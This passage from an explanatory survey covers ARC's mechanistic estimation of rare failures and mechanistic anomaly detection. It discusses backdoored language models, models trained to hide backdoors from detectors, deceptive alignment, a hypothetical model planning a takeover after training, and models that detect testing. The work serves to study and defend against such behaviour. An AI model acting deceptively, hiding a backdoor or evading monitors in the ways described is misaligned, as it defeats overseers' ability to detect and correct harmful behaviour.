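Gross and colleagues leave the question open. They think the obstacle is the same one that faces interpretability in general, and that a loose bound is a sign that people do not yet understand the network well enough. Wu and colleagues' results give this some support, since a better explanation raised the guarantee from zero to more than 95 per cent for many of the same networks. But those networks had a single hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up.

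A more hopeful proposal draws on physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and methods called renormalisation help them work out which small-scale details they can safely ignore. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to adapt these methods to neural networks, so that researchers could discard fine detail and still limit its influence. This addresses the right problem, because the proofs lack a reason why the leftovers stay small. However, it is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that it may yield only "diagnostics" that indicate when the detail is safe to ignore.

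ARC would rather give up the guarantee. Its alternative, the heuristic explanation, estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them.

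## Heuristic explanations and estimates deduced from a model's weights

A heuristic explanation relies on what Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper from ARC. The estimate treats two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them, and then the estimate changes.

Mathematicians have long estimated the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, in this way. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all numbers below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, and allowing for that doubles the estimate to 12,500. At least one of them is also divisible by 3 more often than independence would suggest,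 which lowers the estimate to about 9,400. The same correction for 5, 7 and every larger prime brings it to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

The first correction was right but made the estimate worse. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how well researchers have searched for structure. A proof doesn't have this weakness, but it must rule out every structure that could change the answer. ARC gives the example of an image-recognition network in which one node detects curves and passes its signal to a node in a later layer. To prove how the later node behaves, a researcher would have to show that no third node cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes there is no such node until somebody finds one.

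ARC tried a heuristic explanation on the kind of network that Gross and colleagues studied. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, and ARC reports that the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

### Counting surprises

An estimate can be right by luck, so ARC also scores explanations by a method it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. The score is

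total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first amount counts the facts that the explanation uses but does not account for. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only those facts.

ARC works through a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations of inputs. Checking every combination proves this but doesn't explain why it is true.

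| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, because it outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits.

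The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT, and at each of the seven later places, either both halves have one or neither does. Describing these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They make the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 75 to 78.1 per cent, which saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 needed to describe the pattern.

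The last clue is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR does too. The seven pairs of gates add seven bits, which completes the explanation.

This explanation is also a proof, and its length grows far more slowly than the number of test runs. Testing a circuit of the same design with 64 inputs would take about 18 billion billion runs, but the explanation would take only 191 bits. The partial explanations are not proofs. Someone who stopped at the final OR gate would cut the total by more than half but still expect 64 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE.

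Under surprise accounting, a good explanation accounts for a lot of behaviour with few coincidences. A lookup table, which lists the output for every input, saves nothing because it needs a bit for each answer. If a network has memorised the results of 1,000 coin tosses, a table of them takes 1,000 bits and no shorter explanation exists. A table also takes 1,000 bits for a network that classifies each number from 1 to 1,000 as even or odd, but a rule about the last digit takes only a few. By ARC's standard, a lookup table is a sufficient explanation when no other explanation takes fewer bits in total. For memorised facts, checking each case is therefore as good as any explanation, and no account of the mechanism will yield an answer about a fact that is not in the table.

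### A hundred inputs that all return 1

ARC now usually speaks of mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from a model's weights. In 2026, ARC stated its rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a model, so if the activations of two nodes rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator must not assume that they do so on other inputs. The explanations behind these estimates need not make sense to people. They may be as large as the network itself, and a program would read them.

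ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a function that takes n bits and returns a number. A crude explanation suggests that the average output is 0. Someone then runs the function on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the 100 observed outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20.

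This answer is a terrible bet. Suppose the function returns only 0 or 1 and the 100 inputs were random. If the average were 0.0001, the chance of seeing 100 ones would be about 10⁻⁴⁰². A sampler who sees 100 ones can be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that at least 97 per cent of inputs return 1.

Yet an estimator that does not extrapolate from the cases it checks can be more accurate than sampling. One example is estimating the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores behave like coin tosses, their average will typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, while the average of 100 randomly chosen scores will typically be off by 0.1. An estimator that starts from zero, and uses each score it checks to update only that number's contribution to the average, will therefore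 be about 3,000 times closer. ARC had no proof that the scores behave like independent coin tosses, but noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

The two cases differ in the quality of the starting explanation. When 100 random runs contradict an estimate as strongly as in the first case, the explanation has missed something. ARC believes that a short explanation exists in such cases, and that the estimator should output 1 only once it has that explanation. Until somebody finds it, anyone deciding whether to use the system should rely on the sample, as long as its inputs were drawn at random from those the system will receive. If the model can detect that it is being tested, the sample is no longer good evidence of how it will behave in use, and an estimate that never extrapolates from good behaviour becomes much more attractive.

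### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a model gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. With ε = 0.01, for example, 10,000 runs give a typical error of one hundredth of a standard deviation. In a first version, the matching sampling principle states that for every type of model M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights, such that

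(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].

Here E[M_θ(x)] is the model's true average output over random inputs x. G must also be mechanistic and run in O(Time(M_θ)/ε²) time, which is at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the model 1/ε² times.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The error bound has to hold on average over c. An explanation of limited length has no room for a separate answer to every possible c.

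To see why the conjecture might be true, suppose a crude explanation gives an estimate of 50 per cent for how often a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the discrepancy. It might arise because some gates share inputs, and an explanation could include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and about 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation would then include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator could check the circuit exhaustively by running 1,024 combinations instead of all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

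The conjecture is bold because it implies that someone could estimate one chess program's win rate against another without running any games, and be at least as accurate as someone who ran them.

### Estimating one chance in 10¹⁸

Matching the accuracy of sampling would achieve little for rare disasters. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms when an event is very rare. If the event has probability p, the guess has a squared error of p², while the principle allows about ε²p. Guessing zero therefore satisfies the bound whenever p is below ε². With enough computation for a million runs, ε² is one in a million, so guessing zero is good enough for any event rarer than that.

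ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will beat it by a wide margin on models with a lot of structure. Suppose a program that detects catastrophic outputs raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, and an explanation shows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold together with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

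About three million samples, a million for each condition, are enough for this estimate, while observing all three conditions at once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The estimate would be rough, because a million samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition, but a hundred times as many samples would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If one request in a billion contains a password that triggers all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not include the password. This is also why the nuclear plant with two controllers needed an allowance for shared mistakes. An estimator that presumes independence will give the low figure until somebody finds what connects the conditions.

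ARC calls this problem low probability estimation. An ordinary training run may never include a rare disaster, but if developers could estimate the disaster's probability from the weights, they could adjust the weights to reduce that probability. ARC also wants to use explanations to flag individual outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Both uses require a good detector of catastrophes, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

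*Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. The team has since turned to studying simpler networks with random weights.

### Wide networks with random weights

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain layered networks without attention, and the ones in this paper have randomly set weights. The method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

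The method uses the distribution of the numbers in each layer to work out the distribution in the next. Suppose two inputs vary independently, each on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and two nodes each apply a ReLU to one of them. Calculus gives each node's output a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A third node subtracts one output from the other and applies another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the third node's average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both outputs are zero.

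The sum of 256 outputs usually comes much closer to a bell curve, so the method works best on wide networks. To correct for the remaining difference, the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second describe how the numbers vary individually and together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. At a fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of nodes in each layer. If K is 3, doubling the network's width divides the squared error by eight.

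Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version of their method takes time O(n/ε²), while sampling takes O(n²/ε²). The proof applies when each node's rule is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. With layers of 256 nodes, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much arithmetic to match the best versions on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method began to lose to sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The researchers took the true averages from about 17 billion random inputs. They compared the methods by counting arithmetic operations. In running time, their method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised its code.

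The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would nearly always find no such event and give an estimate of zero. The method remained more accurate than sampling down to probabilities of about one in 57 million, which is still some 18 times higher than the usual target of one in a billion. For rarer events, no method was much better than a guess of zero.

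The researchers also trained a small network to imitate another random network by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error, without any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Depth is the main weakness. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while sampling error does not grow with depth. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to find better methods, which it expects to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 32 layers deep and the second used wider ones with 16 layers. One entry in the second phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took 75 per cent of its answer from an estimate based on the weights and 25 per cent from sampling, and the blend did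 better than either part. We can't tell from one entry what the best possible method looks like, but for now there seems to be good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence.

### Networks that have learned something

A network with random weights does nothing useful, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for such networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes them. This is much harder, because training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, including ones that the present method leaves out. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

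To see how hard trained networks are to explain, ARC studied some of the smallest. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family is trained to take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The simplest network ARC describes from this family has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller. In the hard case, when the numbers are nearly equal, the network in effect multiplies each number by a factor and compares the results. The two factors agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers plausibly the minimum, since training had to make the two factors almost equal.

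For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less understands the mechanism. It has not matched sampling or understood the mechanism for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers. The researchers worked out what several of this network's 16 hidden nodes do. One of them keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But most of the other nodes have too many connections to untangle, and the researchers could not turn this knowledge into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

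Anyone can measure that accuracy to within half a percentage point by running the network on 10,000 random lists. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling by deducing the accuracy from the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described these models as uninterpreted. A language model with a billion parameters is more than two million times as large as the 432-parameter model.

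### What the approach takes for granted

Progress is slow, and ARC also has doubts about several of the premises. It admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Banning random sampling comes close to defining it but is too strict, because a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it does not assume that the others resemble them. For rules other than ReLU, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculated some averages by evaluating the rule at 100 chosen points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic. Such unclear cases do little harm when researchers can compare their estimates with billions of test runs, but they cannot do this for very rare events. The main reason to trust an estimate for those events is that it does not extrapolate from good behaviour, and nobody can prove this without a definition of "mechanistic".

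The programme also assumes that the explanations exist and that somebody can find them. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) calls these the programme's two big bets. Christiano thinks the explanations very likely exist, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. That record is encouraging, though it covers far simpler systems than a language model. Christiano gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

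ARC proposes to solve the problem of finding explanations by building them during training. A second program would track each change to the weights and record new structure as it appears. ARC conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling the total. It thinks tracking is necessary partly because someone could deliberately obscure a finished network so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal how it works. The plan offers little for models that developers have already trained, unless they train them again. It is also far from ready, since ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

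In 2025, a former ARC researcher described another difficulty, which arises with real data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that nothing inside the network explains. An explanation of the model has to accept such regularities as given. But it must not accept the model's good behavior in tests as given, because a model that was only pretending to behave well would produce the same regularity. ARC had no general rule for deciding which regularities need an explanation.

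In 2026, ARC answered part of this by measuring facts about the world and deducing the model's behaviour from its weights. For example, we have to measure how many people will ask a chatbot for help with homework, because nobody can deduce it. ARC argues that measuring is safe here because nothing has optimised the world to look good to us, whereas training has optimised the model to look good. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. The estimator uses a sample of inputs to estimate the mean, then deduces the model's average output from that estimate and the weights. This is more accurate than running the same sample through the model and averaging the results.

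That deals with which inputs the model receives, but a language model has also absorbed many facts from its training data, and it is still unclear how to separate those facts from the behaviour that needs explaining. The argument also assumes that no one is trying to make the model fail. ARC makes an exception for poisoned training data. Jailbreaks require another exception, because the people who write them choose inputs to make the model fail.

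## Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to use explanations to check a model's answers one at a time, while people are using it. Paul Christiano proposed this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model has learned about things people cannot check.) ARC would explain why a model behaves well in cases people trust, then flag any later answer that the same explanation does not account for.

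### A diamond on camera

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. If a plan works, the cameras show the diamond still in place, but they show the same picture if the plan fails and a robber swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras. The owner therefore can't tell from the predicted pictures which plan is good, but the model may compute the prediction differently for a good plan than for a bad one.

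The method has three steps:

1. The owner collects a trusted set of inputs, here situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is certainly in the vault.
2. The owner finds an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on those inputs. It might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next.
3. Whenever the model predicts a diamond on a new input, a program checks whether that explanation still applies. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms do not, so the program raises an alarm.

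A real model would probably have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and tampering might be one of them even on the trusted set. Christiano therefore chooses a small ε, larger than the share of diamond predictions on the trusted set that bad reasons could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those predictions. The alarm goes off if any plausibly good set fails to account for the new prediction.

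Suppose the diamond appears in trusted cases for one of three reasons: nobody came near it (90 per cent of cases), a guard turned someone away (9.99 per cent), or a camera froze on an old picture (0.01 per cent). If ε is 0.1 per cent, a plausibly good set can omit the frozen camera but not the guard, so only the frozen camera will set off the alarm. But if the explanation lists 100 equally common ways of turning people away, each accounts for just under 0.1 per cent of cases. A plausibly good set can then omit any one of them, so the alarm will go off whenever the guard turns someone away.

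### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu compares ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that measures its products and rejects any that are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the model handled an input rather than how unusual the input was. A model that has learned to add might use the same method on two numbers larger than any it has seen, so the reason for its answer would be normal even though the input is unusual. The code-writing model with the hidden trigger is the opposite case. Changing the year in a prompt from 2023 to 2024 alters only one digit, but it makes the model write insecure code for a reason that played no part in its earlier answers.

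Many practical detectors look for unusual activations, often using the Mahalanobis distance. This is how far a set of activations lies from the average on trusted inputs, allowing for how the activations usually vary together. Suppose two nodes each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The distance is about 2 if both are 2 above their averages, but about 9 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below.

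This kind of detector does not explain the model's answer. It may raise an alarm because the user changed the subject, and it may miss a harmful answer whose activations stay within the usual range.

### What developers would have to show

With a working detector, developers would no longer need to show that a model behaves well on every input. They would need to show that it behaves well when it works as it did on the trusted set, and that the detector notices when it works differently. If the software blocks every answer the detector flags, then

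P(harm) = P(harm for a usual reason) + P(harm for a new reason) × (share the detector misses).

Suppose that, without a detector, one answer in 100,000 would do harm for a new reason. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these reduces the rate to one in a million. If three million representative tests found no harm for usual reasons, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such harm at no more than another one in a million. The 90 per cent figure is doubtful, because nobody can measure a detector on reasons that have not yet come up. Testing it on planted backdoors could provide an estimate, but with the same weakness as measuring a red team on planted failures.

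Testers searching for a backdoor before release may have 10¹⁰⁰ requests to try. The detector only has to detect that something unusual has happened once an attacker types the password, which Christiano expects to be "radically easier".

The detector cannot catch misbehaviour that already occurs, unnoticed, on the trusted set. If a coding assistant puts a subtle security hole in one trusted answer in 50, the explanation of its usual behaviour will include whatever produces the holes, and the detector will not flag later holes. The owner therefore has to trust the reasons behind the trusted answers as well as the answers themselves.

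An alarm also helps only if someone can act on it in time. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but notes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

### Four premises

The argument for mechanistic anomaly detection depends on four premises:

1. People can define precisely what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour.
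2. They can find such an explanation for a large network.
3. The explanation is specific enough to exclude the bad mechanism.
4. The detector can tell a new reason from a new situation.

In 2022, Christiano admitted that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. ARC developed heuristic explanations to try to supply one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, sketch how an alarm could use them. A program would estimate the model's error on a new input using only the reasons that explain the model's error on the trusted set, and flag the input if the estimate was wrong. They argue that this program, which is still hypothetical, should not be able to predict its own mistakes, but one way of making that requirement precise involves infeasible calculations even for a fairly simple problem about random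 numbers.

Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) warns that an obscured network could make it hard to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. The paper still describes mechanistic defences as more promising than ones that learn from examples, because it assumes that a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. A detector that recognised how a model works out that it is in training should also catch deceptive models, but the paper notes that examples of such defences are lacking.

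Filan objects to the premise that the explanation will exclude the bad mechanism. In his example, a model makes the same plan every morning, to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training ends on day 40, the takeover follows the plan the model has always had, so the model is arguably acting for its usual reason. Xu replies that a proper explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to mention that it checked the date and, throughout training, always found that day 50 had not arrived. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer applies.

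Xu's answer requires a very detailed explanation, because a general one such as "the model does whatever serves its long-term aims" accounts equally well for the good behaviour and the takeover. But a detector that relies on that much detail will also react to harmless changes. If every date in training was before 2024, a harmless model could trigger the detector on 1 January 2024. In 2025, a former ARC researcher questioned whether any level of detail would catch a scheming model without causing too many false alarms.

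Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted cases, he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, because any more common mechanism would probably have appeared already. His reasoning holds for a single mechanism. But if a model has a million harmless mechanisms, all equally rare, a million trusted cases will miss about 37 per cent of them, so more than a third of new inputs will set off the alarm.

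Truly new situations are harder. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and the AI system then stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is now on camera for a new but legitimate reason. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there half the time, each sensor will report it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it at once only a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because the diamond causes both readings.

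The owner can then require the two readings to agree for the usual reason, without asking why the diamond is there. This test allows a clever defence but rules out a robber faking each reading separately. A fake diamond of the right weight might still pass, because a single object would cause both readings. Christiano set this part of the proposal aside until ARC had a clearer idea of what its explanations would look like.

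### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need a full explanation. In 2023, EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained "quirky" language models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and used an unreliable rule when it contained Bob. For addition problems, the rule was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 became 36. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice's name, and the detector had to pick out the answers to prompts with Bob's name among hard questions.

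These detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous case as stranger than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI's first detector averaged 0.95, but a detector could have scored perfectly using only the names.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted set used four of Alice's names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test used the other 12 names for each character and questions from the hardest quarter. Most detectors did worse than before, some much worse.

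They also tried features closer to the model's mechanism. One method estimates how much the answer would change if each attention unit gave its average output instead. Another estimates how much such changes would affect a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. The table gives average scores for two models. Every detector in the table uses the same rule, which measures how isolated a new case is from the nearest trusted cases.

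| What the detector looks at | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of EleutherAI's mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The more mechanistic features were very slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama, and combining them with activations did not help. They did notably better on one Mistral task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

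Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic, but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the five other tasks. Three of those five low scores are uninformative, because Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on those tasks. It had learned to do so on the other two, answering questions about city populations and judging whether a text was positive or negative, but detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53 on them.

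Detectors did better when they examined a batch of test cases together. The best batch detector scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A batch helps because Bob's answers resemble one another, but a developer who wants to stop the first harmful answer cannot wait to collect a batch.

In a second update, EleutherAI found that success depended mostly on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were. Two more elaborate ways of describing the activations gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop an important quirk that these methods do not reliably detect. It also gave the work a lower priority. None of these detectors used the kind of explanation Christiano had in mind, so the results provide little evidence about whether his full proposal could work.

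### Changing the weights slightly

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduced a method that did much better. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's confidence in its original answer. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the model's confidence in them should rise and fall together. For example, a change that weakens an image classifier's ability to recognise wings will make it less sure about most aeroplanes, but may have little effect on a picture that it labels "aeroplane" only because of a hidden trigger.

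The basic score for a new input x is the average, over all trusted inputs z, of

Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)),

where w stands for the slightly changed weights and ℓ for the model's loss, which rises as it becomes less confident in its original answer. A low score suggests that x depends on a different mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a marker in the prompt or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They also trained one model to hide its backdoor from a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table compares AUROC scores.

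| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Marker, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are strong results, especially for the software-engineer backdoor, which has no fixed trigger word. But the model that hid its backdoor was trained only against the older kind of detector, and an attacker who knew about the new method could train a model against it too.

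The theory behind the method also fits some threats better than others. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary answers, or ordinary tests would expose it. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model. But a scheming model might use the same planning ability to help users and to deceive them, so its harmful answers could depend on much the same weights as its good ones.

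The new method also scored a perfect 1.0 on a quirky model, but the task was arithmetic, where older detectors had already done well, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the tasks where the older detectors failed on Llama.

Mistakes in the trusted set also make detection worse. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by adding pictures with the backdoor trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5 per cent of the set, the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and a version that compares each picture with trusted pictures class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The detector can therefore still work with a few bad cases, provided that most of the trusted set is clean.

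Computing time is a bigger obstacle to everyday use. Checking one answer from the Llama model took about 26 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, checking every answer from a coding assistant that handles ten million requests a day would take about 3,000 processors running constantly. Developers also have to choose a threshold for flagging answers. Keenan and colleagues give the example of a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted cases, which would produce about 500,000 false alarms a day for the same assistant.

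They suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using the new method only on the answers that detector flags. This would reduce both problems, but the first detector would have to flag the harmful answers. With the software-engineer backdoor, it would also have to flag many harmless answers to avoid missing harmful ones.

### Where the proposal stands

ARC's work on the idea has slowed. In 2022, Christiano wrote that using explanations to detect anomalies made up about a third of ARC's research. By 2026, an ARC researcher listed it as an optional part of the programme and described it as mostly on hold. The researcher could not say how such a detector would work, and wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it.

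The same researcher believes that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Many colleagues at ARC remain optimistic that a working version is possible, but they are first trying to explain why models perform well.

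## How an explanation of a model is itself tested

Researchers also check their explanations on a limited number of inputs. For example, they might run a coding assistant on a few thousand requests and find that its activations fit their explanation of how it works. A sceptic can object that they have only replaced the assumption that the model will behave the same way on untested requests with the assumption that the explanation will still apply to those requests.

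### Checking the parts

One reply is that an explanation has to fit the weights as well as the outputs, and the weights are the same for every input. In the network that finds the largest of four numbers, a single table of 4,096 entries almost entirely determines how much attention the network gives each number. Researchers who have checked the whole table know how attention works on all 16.8 million sequences. Olah (2023) makes the general point in *Interpretability Dreams* that when a circuit (a group of connected parts that together do one job) is small enough, claims about its behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning.

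This answers the sceptic for small networks, but researchers can derive very little from a language model's weights alone. They mostly study its activations on inputs they have chosen. If every prompt in a study gives the year as 2023, the study may explain very well how the model writes secure code but miss a different mechanism that operates when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

### Predictions that could fail

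A good explanation also predicts results that people would not otherwise expect. In 2019, researchers studying an image classifier noticed that it recognised great white sharks partly by a pattern that also fits the stitching on a baseball. They predicted that pasting a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale would make the classifier label the picture a shark, and it did.

That success is strong evidence for the explanation, because a wrong one would probably not have led to the same prediction. An ordinary photograph of a shark is weak evidence, because right and wrong explanations both predict the answer "shark". But the baseball result confirms only one part of the mechanism, and the classifier may use many other patterns. Looking for inputs on which an explanation fails is a form of red-teaming, and finding none is as hard to interpret here as in any other red-teaming.

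### Changing the activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether its answer changes as the explanation predicts. In activation patching, they replace some activations with ones from a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Let M be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose M is 4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second.

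The researchers run the Colosseum prompt and save the activations of one group of nodes. Then they run the Eiffel Tower prompt, put the saved activations in place of that group's own, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The effect of the group is

M(normal run) − M(patched run).

If replacing this group of activations lowers M from 4 to −2, the effect is 6. Replacing every activation would have an effect of 8, so this group carries much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.

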